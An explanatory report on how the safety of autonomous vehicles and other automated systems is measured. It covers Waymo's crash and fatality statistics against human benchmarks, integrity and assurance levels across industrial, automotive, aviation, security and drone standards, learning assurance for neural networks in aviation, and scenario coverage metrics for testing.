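By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three observed.

A count as small as three depends partly on chance. The 95% interval for the average number of such crashes over this distance is 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet averaging 0.62 would have three or more 2.5% of the time, and a fleet averaging 8.77 would have three or fewer 2.5% of the time. These averages are about 1% and 15% of the human benchmark of 58, so the reduction lies between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact.

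The estimate has quickly become more precise. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes over the 220 million miles to March 2026, with an interval of roughly 82% to 99%. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies 50 expected and three observed. Waymo's figures to December 2025 imply 38 expected and also three observed.

The interval accounts only for chance, and errors in either count could matter more. Waymo includes a crash at this level only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and marks the crash "unknown" until it receives the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. A motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in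 nearby Tempe in September 2025. Waymo's Phoenix figures imply only one serious crash, so at least one of these two is missing from the count, perhaps because Waymo is still waiting for a police report or because police recorded a less severe injury.

Only large corrections of this kind would change the conclusion. If the true count were six, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96%. If the count is right but the benchmark is twice as high as it should be, the reduction is again about 90%, with an interval of 70% to 98%.

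### Deaths

At the death rate RAND used for human drivers, about 2.4 deaths would be expected in 220 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 9% chance of driving that far without a death. By June, the expected number of deaths had risen to 3.0 and the chance of having none had fallen to 5%.

Reyes Law's *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of the records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026 and finds nothing to establish that a Waymo caused a death. NBC Bay Area described the earliest, in San Francisco in January 2025, as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown in front of another car. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, classes this crash as "Fatality",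 a category based on the worst injury, regardless of fault. In the third crash, in Dallas, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes both happened within Waymo's 271 million miles. RAND's rate is a poor comparison because it counts deaths rather than vehicles and includes motorways. Teoh and colleagues provide a better one: in Waymo's cities, people driving on ordinary streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six. It had two, a third as many, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. If Waymo's fatal crashes continue at a third of the human rate, the whole interval will be below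 the human rate at around 410 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, the fleet would reach that total in early 2027.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to make a separate claim about deaths, and counts them with serious injuries. Its other evidence comes from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

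It has become hard to dispute that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, as measured by injuries, on the streets they now serve. In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than people, and this is still true for deaths.

### The insurers' count

Teoh and colleagues read narratives of crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This avoided having to estimate how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation was off, 736 crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024 remained. They judged 159 of these definitely or possibly reportable. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered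 about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers counted as reportable. Their sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymos. Counting all of them would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 they were sure were reportable would make it 88% lower. The researchers cautiously included the doubtful cases. The federal data support their classification, with police involvement noted in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of the rest.

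For injury crashes, the institute and Waymo arrive at nearly the same reduction from very different rates.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, five areas to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, four areas, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

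The institute left out minor injuries that a human driver would not have reported, and Waymo added unreported human crashes to its benchmark, so both of Waymo's overall rates are about two and a half times higher than the institute's. In San Francisco, the human benchmarks differ by a factor of more than five. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since the institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its taxis use most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the San Francisco figure depend on a model. Waymo publishes the data others need to check it.

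The reductions also grow with severity, from 68% for all reportable crashes to 95% for serious ones. In many minor crashes, another driver hits the Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos only 40% less often than human-driven cars, and that smaller reduction could be due to chance.

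Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction, though they still explain some of it.

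The institute made independent judgements in its study, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports written by the operators. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations for this reason. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the federal data were not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

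### What an average can hide

A large overall reduction in crashes can hide a higher risk to a small group of road users. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 65 of them involving cyclists. Waymo's cars had 183, nine of them involving cyclists. If they had been twice as dangerous to cyclists as human drivers, with 130 such crashes, the overall reduction would still have been 70%. Waymo publishes separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and all three show reductions above 80%. It has no category for children or wheelchair users, so a fault that endangered only them could go unnoticed in the pedestrian figures. Small groups also have few crashes, which makes their rates uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found only three reportable crashes with cyclists, which put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62%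 below to nearly four times as high.

Crash rates in a new city are also uncertain because there are so few crashes to count. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower to more than three times higher. For Atlanta, Waymo now reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its pooled comparison until the city had enough miles. This is statistically sound, but it means the pooled figure describes established cities and is of little use for spotting problems in new ones. None of the five areas gets much snow, and human benchmarks for serious crashes vary almost fourfold between Phoenix and San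 Francisco.

Pooling software versions can also hide a faulty update. Waymo combines all its driverless miles because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare, and says researchers have long done the same with technologies such as automatic emergency braking. But if an update made the fleet as dangerous as human drivers for a week, it would probably cause no more than one serious crash over that week's 4 million miles. One more crash would lower the pooled reduction only from 95% to 93%.

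Waymo had two known defects while its score against the human benchmark was improving. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* puts the estimated share with the defect at 100%. In July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. The score could improve despite these defects because floods are too rare to affect the average much and the human benchmark excludes motorways.

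### Mistakes people would not make

An autonomous car can be safer than human drivers on average and still fail in ways that few of them would. In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, rolled over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. A month earlier, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

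There is a strong argument for judging an autonomous car by the injuries it causes, however strange its errors, as long as the metric captures the harm. A broken leg is equally bad whatever caused it, and a regulator who banned the car for its odd mistakes would leave people exposed to the more frequent, ordinary mistakes of human drivers. But Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit. It therefore excludes the pickup truck's fall and delays to emergency services. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) recounts one such delay, in which a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

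Unusual errors also deserve separate examination because a whole fleet can share one fault. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down in Wuhan, and its robotaxis stopped across the city, including on motorways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. A low average crash rate over past miles would not have ruled out such a failure.

Some errors that seem peculiar to autonomous vehicles are also common among human drivers. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining cases in Austin in which Waymos passed stopped school buses. In one case, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt before the Waymo drove on. Six vehicles passed the same bus, including a passenger car right behind the Waymo.

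### Which human driver to beat

The average human driving record includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that it reflects how people do drive rather than how well a person could drive, and that beating it does not make a system "safe".

Suppose, with invented figures, that impaired and distracted driving makes up 5% of miles but 40% of serious crashes. Sober, attentive drivers then crash at 63% of the average rate. A car that beats the average by 30% would crash at 70% of that rate, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to riding in it would be taking a greater risk. Waymo's cars would still do much better than these drivers. The 58 expected crashes would fall to about 37, and Waymo's three would be 92% fewer.

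Waymo's researchers compared its cars with the average human driver because they wanted to know what the cars change on today's roads, and the average is the right comparison for that. A stricter comparison would use only sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so their crash rate can't be calculated. In other work, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. The United Nations' vehicle rules likewise refer to a "competent and careful" driver. Waymo also cites insurance data on 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

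The company uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether its cars are safe enough. It treats the crash comparison as a later check on that decision and does not present it as proof.

### Why takeovers are a poor substitute

A developer still testing with safety drivers has few crashes to compare, and may report takeovers instead. Takeovers have no human benchmark, because ordinary drivers have nobody to take over from them. The number of takeovers also depends on the drivers' instructions, as developer B's figure did. Suppose one company tells its safety drivers to take over early. They do so 500 times in a million miles, and one takeover in a hundred prevents a crash. A rival tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 100 times in the same distance, but one takeover in ten prevents a crash. The rival has a fifth as many takeovers, but without them its car would have crashed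 ten times, compared with five for the first company's car.

Those fractions can only come from a model. Takeover counts also don't measure how severe the avoided crash would have been, so a takeover that prevents a scraped bumper counts the same as one that prevents a death.

Safety drivers can also distort crash counts. If a safety driver grabs the wheel a second before impact, a company could classify the crash as human driving. Teoh and colleagues therefore counted such crashes as automated driving. They found 25 reportable Waymo crashes outside driverless operation, but could not calculate a crash rate for them because Waymo publishes only its driverless miles.

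## Integrity and assurance levels

Measuring a crash rate requires vehicles that have already travelled a long way, so engineers who have to approve a braking controller or an autopilot before anyone uses it mostly work with levels. A level is a grade on a short scale that specifies, depending on the scheme, how rarely a function must fail, how rigorously people must develop it, or how deeply an evaluator must examine it. The label gives little indication of which, and its rank varies between schemes. Level A is the strictest grade for aircraft software but the loosest for car electronics, and level 4 is the top of the main industrial scale but the middle of the main security one.

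| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | What determines the level | What the level fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial electronics | SIL 1 to 4 | Risk reduction the function must deliver | A band of failure rates, plus development methods |
| ISO 26262, cars | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Development methods and some hardware targets |
| DO-178C, aircraft software | E to A | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft | Development objectives and independent checks |
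| Common Criteria, security products | EAL1 to 7 | The choice of the developer or buyer | Depth of evaluation |
| SORA, drone operations | SAIL I to VI | Risk to people on the ground and in the air | Safety measures and the evidence for them |

### Failure bands and what they leave out

IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, applies to functions such as the system that stops an industrial robot when somebody enters its cage. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has a band of permitted failure rates. These are the bands for functions that work continuously or have to act more than once a year:

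| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Engineers calculate this rate only for random hardware failures. Suppose that in every 100 million hours the robot's light curtain fails dangerously twice, the controller's electronics once and the brake three times. The total of six is within the band for SIL 3. It excludes software faults because IEC 61508 treats them as systematic, meaning they are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. To address them, the standard prescribes development techniques that become more demanding at each level. If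 the software failed dangerously once in a million hours despite these techniques, the function's true failure rate would be in the SIL 1 band, but the calculation would still give SIL 3.

Car makers use ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018. They rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how easily people could avoid the harm. The standard gives the resulting automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

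If a car fails to brake for stationary traffic on a main road, people could die (S3), and cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4). If at least 99% of drivers would brake in time themselves, the event is simply controllable (C1), and the total of 8 gives ASIL B. With nobody in the driver's seat, controllability becomes C3, and the total of 10 gives ASIL D. The level rises by two grades because there is no driver to brake instead, even if the software is identical and fails just as often in both cars.

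ISO 26262 also suggests limits for random hardware failures. The limit is one failure per 100 million hours for ASIL D and one per 10 million hours for both ASIL B and C. ASIL A has no limit. B and C therefore differ in how people develop the system and how many of its own faults it must detect.

Aircraft engineers set assurance levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) supplements the system-level guidance in ARP4754B. Under that guidance, a function whose failure could be catastrophic normally gets design assurance level A. Hazardous failures lead to level B, major ones to C and minor ones to D, while level E is for failures with no effect on safety. Regulators use the same categories to limit failure rates. A catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a major one less than once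 in 100,000.

The software standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, then converts the level into a list of objectives for the development team, such as tracing every requirement to code and all code back to a requirement. There are 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of them at level A and five at level C. DO-178C rules out treating a level as a failure rate. The level describes work done on the software, while the failure rate is a requirement on the aircraft's function. Readers easily confuse the two because safety engineers often print them in the same table.

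Car and aircraft engineers can also meet a strict requirement with two independent parts, each built to a lower level. In a car, two ASIL B channels can together meet an ASIL D requirement if the developer shows that no single cause will disable both. This is reasonable for two different sensors but less so for two programs, because Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions often fail on the same inputs.

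The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products (current edition 2022), define assurance levels by the evidence and testing required, and specify no failure rate. At EAL1, the lowest evaluation assurance level, the evaluator tests the product against a description of its functions. At EAL4 the evaluator also reads design documents and at least a sample of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design. Evaluators also try to break in, and at higher levels they must assume a more capable attacker.

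An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly a product's security claims were examined, but the developer chooses those claims. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. The certificate was valid, but it offered little assurance about a computer connected to the internet. A product with modest claims and a high level may protect its owner less than one with ambitious claims and a low level. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for audits of general-purpose AI likewise describe how thorough an audit is.

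### A drone carrying blood samples

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for working out what a drone operator must show before a regulator permits a flight. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024. SORA assigns a level to the operation rather than the drone, so the same drone can be at level II over empty fields and level V over a town.

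Suppose a hospital wants to send blood samples to a laboratory by drone. The drone has a wingspan of 2.4 metres and cruises at 30 metres per second. It will fly out of its pilot's sight, 100 metres above farmland and villages with up to 400 inhabitants per square kilometre.

The first step is to find the ground risk class, which is 5 in SORA's table for a drone up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second over fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. Each class represents roughly a tenfold change in risk. The hospital's drone has a parachute that reduces the danger to people below by about 90%, so the hospital can deduct one point, for a final class of 4.

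The air risk runs from class a, where meeting another aircraft is very unlikely, to class d. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet (about 150 metres) over countryside is class b. To fly there, the hospital needs a way to detect about half of the aircraft that come near, such as a receiver for the position signals many of them broadcast.

A second table combines the two classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which for this flight is III. Small changes to the plan can raise it:

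| Operation | Ground risk | Air risk | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 4 | b | III |
| No credit for the parachute | 5 | b | IV |
| Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre | 5 | c | IV |
| Through controlled airspace around a major airport | 4 | d | VI |

SAIL III determines how robustly the hospital has to meet each of 17 safety objectives. Robustness depends on integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance, which is how good the evidence for it is. The lower of the two sets the level of robustness. Broadly, an operator's own declaration gives low assurance, supporting evidence such as test results gives medium assurance, and validation by a competent third party gives high assurance. If the parachute works very well but the hospital's only evidence is the manufacturer's claim, the parachute's robustness is low. A parachute with low robustness gets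 no deduction, so the operation moves up to SAIL IV.

At SAIL III, the operating procedures need high robustness, so the hospital has to test its emergency procedures and have a third party validate them. Crew training needs medium robustness, which means keeping evidence of a suitable training programme. The drone's design for safety and reliability needs only low robustness, for which an analysis of what happens when parts fail can be enough. SORA does not require the makers of essential components to follow an airworthiness standard until SAIL IV. In June, EUROCAE (2026), a European body that writes aviation standards, announced guidelines for meeting the SAIL III and IV objectives unrelated to the drone's design. The hospital must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area, and the requirements for this are stricter if a crowd or an airport is nearby.

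SORA comes closer than the other schemes to linking a level with the behaviour of the whole system. The calculation behind version 2.5 associates SAIL III with at most one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and each higher level with a rate ten times lower. Flying 3,000 hours without a loss of control would support the SAIL III figure at 95% confidence, by the formula for a clean record. Ten drones flying six hours a day would need 50 days. The same test at SAIL VI would take 3 million hours, so an operator has to rely mainly on evidence about the design. Meeting the 17 objectives does not measure the rate, however. Several of them also concern the training, coordination and fitness of a remote crew, so they are poorly suited to a drone that makes its own decisions.

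### Whether rigour prevents failures

Assurance levels are useful for safety only if the extra rigour they require removes dangerous faults. Decent evidence supports some individual techniques. In 2000, Dupuy and Leveson tested the attitude-control software of the HETE-2 satellite, first against its functional requirements and then with the extra tests needed for level A code coverage. The extra tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed.

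The evidence that whole assurance levels reduce defects is weaker. British analysts examined software for the C-130J military transport aircraft after its developers had completed it to level A or B. They found no clear difference in defect density between the two levels, but large differences between programming languages. Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives, so levels A and D could still differ greatly. However, the result undermines the idea that each higher level brings a predictable improvement.

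Airliners have an excellent record with software developed to the strictest levels, and rigorous development probably deserves some of the credit. But these aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, and their manufacturers repair faults found in service. Nobody has isolated the effect of the level by having teams build the same product to different levels and operating every version long enough to count failures.

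Rigour also can't make up for a wrong requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after MCAS, a flight-control function, repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as a major hazard, two categories below catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to react quickly. It had also allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger the function. The software did what its requirements specified, so checking the code against them more thoroughly would not have exposed the problem.

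Even a strong average effect would not let an assessor convert a level into a probability of failure. Suppose 95 out of 100 programs written to the strictest level have no dangerous fault, and the other five each fail once in 10,000 hours. The average failure rate is then five per million hours, which is 5,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures on an airliner. To infer from the level that a program meets that limit of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor would have to know that fewer than one program in 100,000 had such a fault. Testing each program would not solve the problem, because tests cannot feasibly demonstrate such low rates.

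A level could still help justify the prior confidence used in conservative Bayesian inference if there are records of how software at that level later performed. Few such records exist for autonomous systems. The SCSC, a professional network of safety engineers, published assurance objectives for autonomous systems and acknowledged that the objectives had a much stronger basis in theory than in practice (SCSC, 2022).

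### How one test can cover a neural network

The link between rigour and behaviour is weaker still for learned components, and code coverage is the clearest case. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Take an aircraft program that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet *and* its landing gear is up. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement, and one test at low altitude with the gear up is enough. Level B requires the decision to come out both ways, which takes a second test. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own:

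| Test | Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

Under DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests execute. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. This works because different parts of the code produce different behaviours.

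A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The code around them is a short set of loops that multiply, add and pass on the results, and it runs in full for every input. *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2019) records that panellists at a 2019 workshop on assured autonomy pointed out that a single test case can satisfy the coverage rule while showing almost nothing about whether the network classifies inputs correctly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who are engineers at aircraft and avionics companies, makes the same point, noting that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. If a tester replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one image would still produce 100% coverage.

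Other assurance schemes are also hard to apply to machine learning. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, but a neural network that misses a pedestrian may be running exactly as built. Car makers handle that case under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which does not define integrity levels. Common Criteria evaluators read source code at EAL4, but they learn little from reading a file of millions of weights. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

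### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators are replacing the coverage rule with learning assurance, a set of requirements on data, training and measured performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out objectives for it in a series of concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe these objectives in detail. The network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on a taxiway centreline can illustrate how they would work.

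The developer first defines the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi, such as rain, darkness and faded paint, and shows that the images cover them and have correct labels. It then trains the network and measures its errors on separate images. It must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the network might do on images it has never seen. Finally, the developer freezes the network, transfers it to the aircraft's computer and shows that the transfer has not degraded its behaviour. Engineers draw the process as a W, in which one V covers data and training and the other covers conventional development.

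The quantified limit is an improvement on coverage because it concerns what the network does, but it is still far from an aviation failure rate. If the network made no unacceptable error on 100,000 independent images, the formula for a clean record would support a bound of about one error in 33,000 images. At ten images a second, that would allow one error every 56 minutes, while aviation allows a major failure only once in 100,000 hours. The rest of the aircraft has to compensate, for example by ignoring a single reading that disagrees with the ones before it, though that won't help if a patch of wet paint misleads the network for ten seconds.

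Regulators have kept learned components away from the most critical functions. EASA said it would initially accept them only at design assurance levels C and D, and only if developers trained them offline on labelled examples. A developer can't claim a lower level for a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA has a separate set of levels for the division of authority between people and machines. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it teams with a person, and at level 3 it provides advanced automation. These levels do not replace design assurance levels, because a level 1 system could have a critical job and a level 3 system a trivial one.

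The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network was at level D because its failure would have only minor effects. Collins submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed with the company on a way to show compliance. The project was a useful trial of the paperwork, but it provides little guidance for a network that steers the aircraft, because a pilot can ignore a bad altitude recommendation.

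The two regulators also took part in the committee drafting a common standard, which SAE International, an engineering society, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe a first edition for networks that do not learn in service, up to level C. The number of objectives in that edition depends on the level, and it leaves out information security and human factors.

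Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA was concerned that the draft emphasized the development process over the finished network. The FAA expected developers to set requirements for the network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The concern is reasonable, because decades of experience with ordinary software have produced only patchy evidence that a rigorous process leads to a low failure rate, and there is hardly any such experience with learned components. Measuring the finished network is more direct, but the measurements depend on the test data resembling real-world conditions, and only a careful data collection process can justify believing that they do.

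Neither the standard nor the European rules were final in late 2026. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026 and had received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group also plans for June 2027 a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, they limit how critical an AI system may be at first and forbid learning during operation, so developers must retrain offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas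 of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. The committee had not agreed even on initial guidance for learned components at design assurance levels A and B.

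## Coverage of operating conditions and the credibility of simulation

Under EASA's learning assurance, developers have to show that their images cover the conditions in which an aircraft will taxi. Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that tests have exercised. It concerns the world around the system, unlike code coverage, so it makes sense for a neural network. It can expose gaps in testing that a failure rate doesn't show. But a coverage figure depends on how somebody has divided the world into conditions.

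*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines scenario class coverage, the basic metric for test drives. A classifier sorts each recorded stretch of driving into a class, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number the classifier can distinguish. The method also counts how often each class occurred and lists the classes that never did.

### Nine tests or eighty-one

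Suppose the developer of a driverless taxi describes its conditions by weather (dry, rain or fog), light (day, dusk or night), road (city street, main road or country road) and other road users (cars only, cyclists or pedestrians). Four factors with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Far fewer tests are enough to include every *pair* of values, such as fog with cyclists or night with a country road:

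| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | City street | Cars only |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Main road | Cyclists |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Country road | Pedestrians |
| 4 | Rain | Day | Main road | Pedestrians |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Country road | Cars only |
| 6 | Rain | Night | City street | Cyclists |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Country road | Cyclists |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | City street | Pedestrians |
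| 9 | Fog | Night | Main road | Cars only |

Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because weather and light alone have nine pairs of values. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with five values each have 9.8 million combinations, but about 40 tests can cover all their pairs.

The developer could truthfully report that these nine tests cover 100% of pairs, 33% of triples or 11% of full combinations. The same nine tests would cover 8% of full combinations if an assessor split rain into drizzle and downpour, and 33% if the assessor ignored light.

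Pairwise testing works well if most faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. That is plausible for a program with a faulty rule for rain at night, but less certain for a camera network. The network might handle any two of rain, darkness and pedestrians together, but miss a pedestrian among headlight reflections on a wet road at night. None of the nine tests includes all three conditions, and covering every triple would take 27 tests.

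One test per combination is also weak evidence about a learned system. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* that such a system may behave as expected on one input and go wrong on a similar one, which limits what any coverage figure can establish. A taxi that passes test 6 has handled one cyclist on one wet night. The number of times each class occurred is therefore at least as important as the coverage percentage.

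### Counting conditions or weighting them

A plain count gives fog as much weight as dry daylight. An assessor may prefer to weight each condition by how often the car will meet it, or by how much harm it is likely to bring. These invented figures show how far the results can differ:

| Condition | Share of miles | Share of expected serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70% | 30% |
| Dry, night | 15% | 25% |
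| Wet, day | 10% | 15% |
| Wet, night | 4% | 20% |
| Fog | 1% | 10% |

A developer who tests only the first three conditions covers 60% of them by count, 95% by miles and 70% by harm. A developer who tests every condition except dry daylight covers 80% by count and 30% by miles, but also 70% by harm.

Driving data can supply the weights for frequency. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour with a category of scenario. Software tags what each vehicle is doing, such as braking or changing lanes, and analysts search for the combination of tags that describes the category and count the matches. The count is a fair guide only if the data come from the car's own operational design domain. Weights for harm are harder to justify, because they usually come from crashes involving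 human drivers, and an automated car may have different weaknesses. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists frequency, criticality and complexity among the criteria for evaluating test cases.

Some researchers deliberately ignore how often scenarios occur. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios, meaning how much of the space of possible speeds and distances leads to danger. A scenario might count as dangerous if the time to collision (how long the car would take to reach the vehicle in front at current speeds) drops too low. This measure doesn't require collecting large amounts of traffic data, whereas the crash rate is the same sum with each scenario weighted by its probability.

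The two measures can rank cars in opposite orders. Suppose car 1 is in danger in 2% of the space, but meets those situations only once in 10,000 encounters. Car 2 is in danger in 1% of the space and meets those situations once in 1,000 encounters. Car 2 has half the dangerous volume but is in danger ten times as often on the road. The volume also depends on the choice of scale. If gaps between cars range from 0.1 to 75 metres, those under 5 metres take up 6.5% of the range when measured in metres, but 98% when measured as one divided by the gap, as in some traffic models. Volume is useful for finding weaknesses in a design but is a poor basis for claims about risk.

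### Conditions missing from the list

Each of these percentages is calculated from a list of conditions, so a developer can reach 100% no matter how much the list omits. A car tested against a list whose only entry for water is "rain" could reach full coverage and still drive into flooded lanes, which was the defect behind one of Waymo's recalls in 2026.

Nobody can name what is missing, but a developer can estimate how often it will turn up. The method comes from I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a paper on the computer analysis of sentences, gives the general formula. If N_r is the number of kinds seen exactly r times, a kind seen r times gets the adjusted count

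r* = (r + 1) × N_(r+1) / N_r

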